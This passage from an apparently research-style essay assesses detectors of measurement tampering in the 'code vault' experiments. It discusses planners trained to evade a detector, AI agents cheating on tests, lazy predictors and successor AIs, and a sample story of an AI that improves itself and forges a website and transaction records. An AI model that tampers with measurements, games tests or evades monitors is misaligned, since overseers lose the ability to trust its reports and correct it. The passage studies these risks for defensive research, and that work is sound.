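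High scores can also reflect shortcuts in the data. According to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a classifier that only counts words, ignoring their order, can predict the labels of some public safety datasets. A probe that does well on those datasets may have learned nothing about the model's beliefs. The paper's remedy is to build pairs of examples that are identical except for the few words that decide the label. For the vault, this could mean two programs that differ only in whether the robber takes the glass or the diamond.

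None of these experiments trained a planner to get past the detector. Roger and colleagues call this a gap in their own work and suggest rewarding an agent for actions that the detector doesn't flag. I expect the detector's scores would fall under such training, since it favors whatever the detector misses. Canavan and colleagues cite related evidence that training language models on people's approval made them more convincing without making them more accurate. An owner therefore can't infer from a score of 0.98 on a fixed set of fakes how the detector would do against a planner that has learned from the detector's mistakes.

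Researchers built the fakes in these experiments by hand, but agents elsewhere already cheat on some tests on their own. NIST, the US standards body, warns that this cheating is starting to cause problems for the people who run the tests, and that the problems may get worse if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

### Lazy predictors, successors and tampering beyond human understanding

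The cases that caused the most trouble in theory are largely missing from these experiments. Roger and colleagues chose tasks where they hoped a model would have to work out the truth before it could predict the measurements, but they had no simple way to confirm that it did. This assumption fails for a lazy predictor, which can predict the measurements without first working out the truth.

The code vault resembles a simulated feed in one respect. Some actions replace the whole vault with a fake that has the properties of a vault with a diamond in it, and after that a model could predict the tests without tracking the original diamond. But the programs contain only a few actions and a short list of objects, so skipping the tracking would save a model very little computation. A better test would use long programs in which tracking takes a lot of computation, and compare fakes in which the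 diamond's location stops affecting the tests early on with fakes in which it matters until the end. If detectors did much worse on the first kind, that would be evidence of lazy prediction.

The experiments don't include successor AIs either. The programs in the code vault don't build new agents. In one of the sample stories, an AI improves itself far beyond its original design, but the story also describes the forged website and false transaction records the AI will use. The detector can therefore read about the tampering in the plan, which it couldn't do with a successor.

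People also understand every fake in these collections, because people wrote the templates or told GPT-4 what to include. This is hard to avoid, since researchers can't score a detector without knowing the right answers. They can get around it by using questions that people can't answer well but whose answers are on record. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* does this with pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, because language models are far better than people at telling which is which. A vault test of this kind would need tampering that people couldn't recognize from the plan or the footage but could confirm afterwards by opening the vault.
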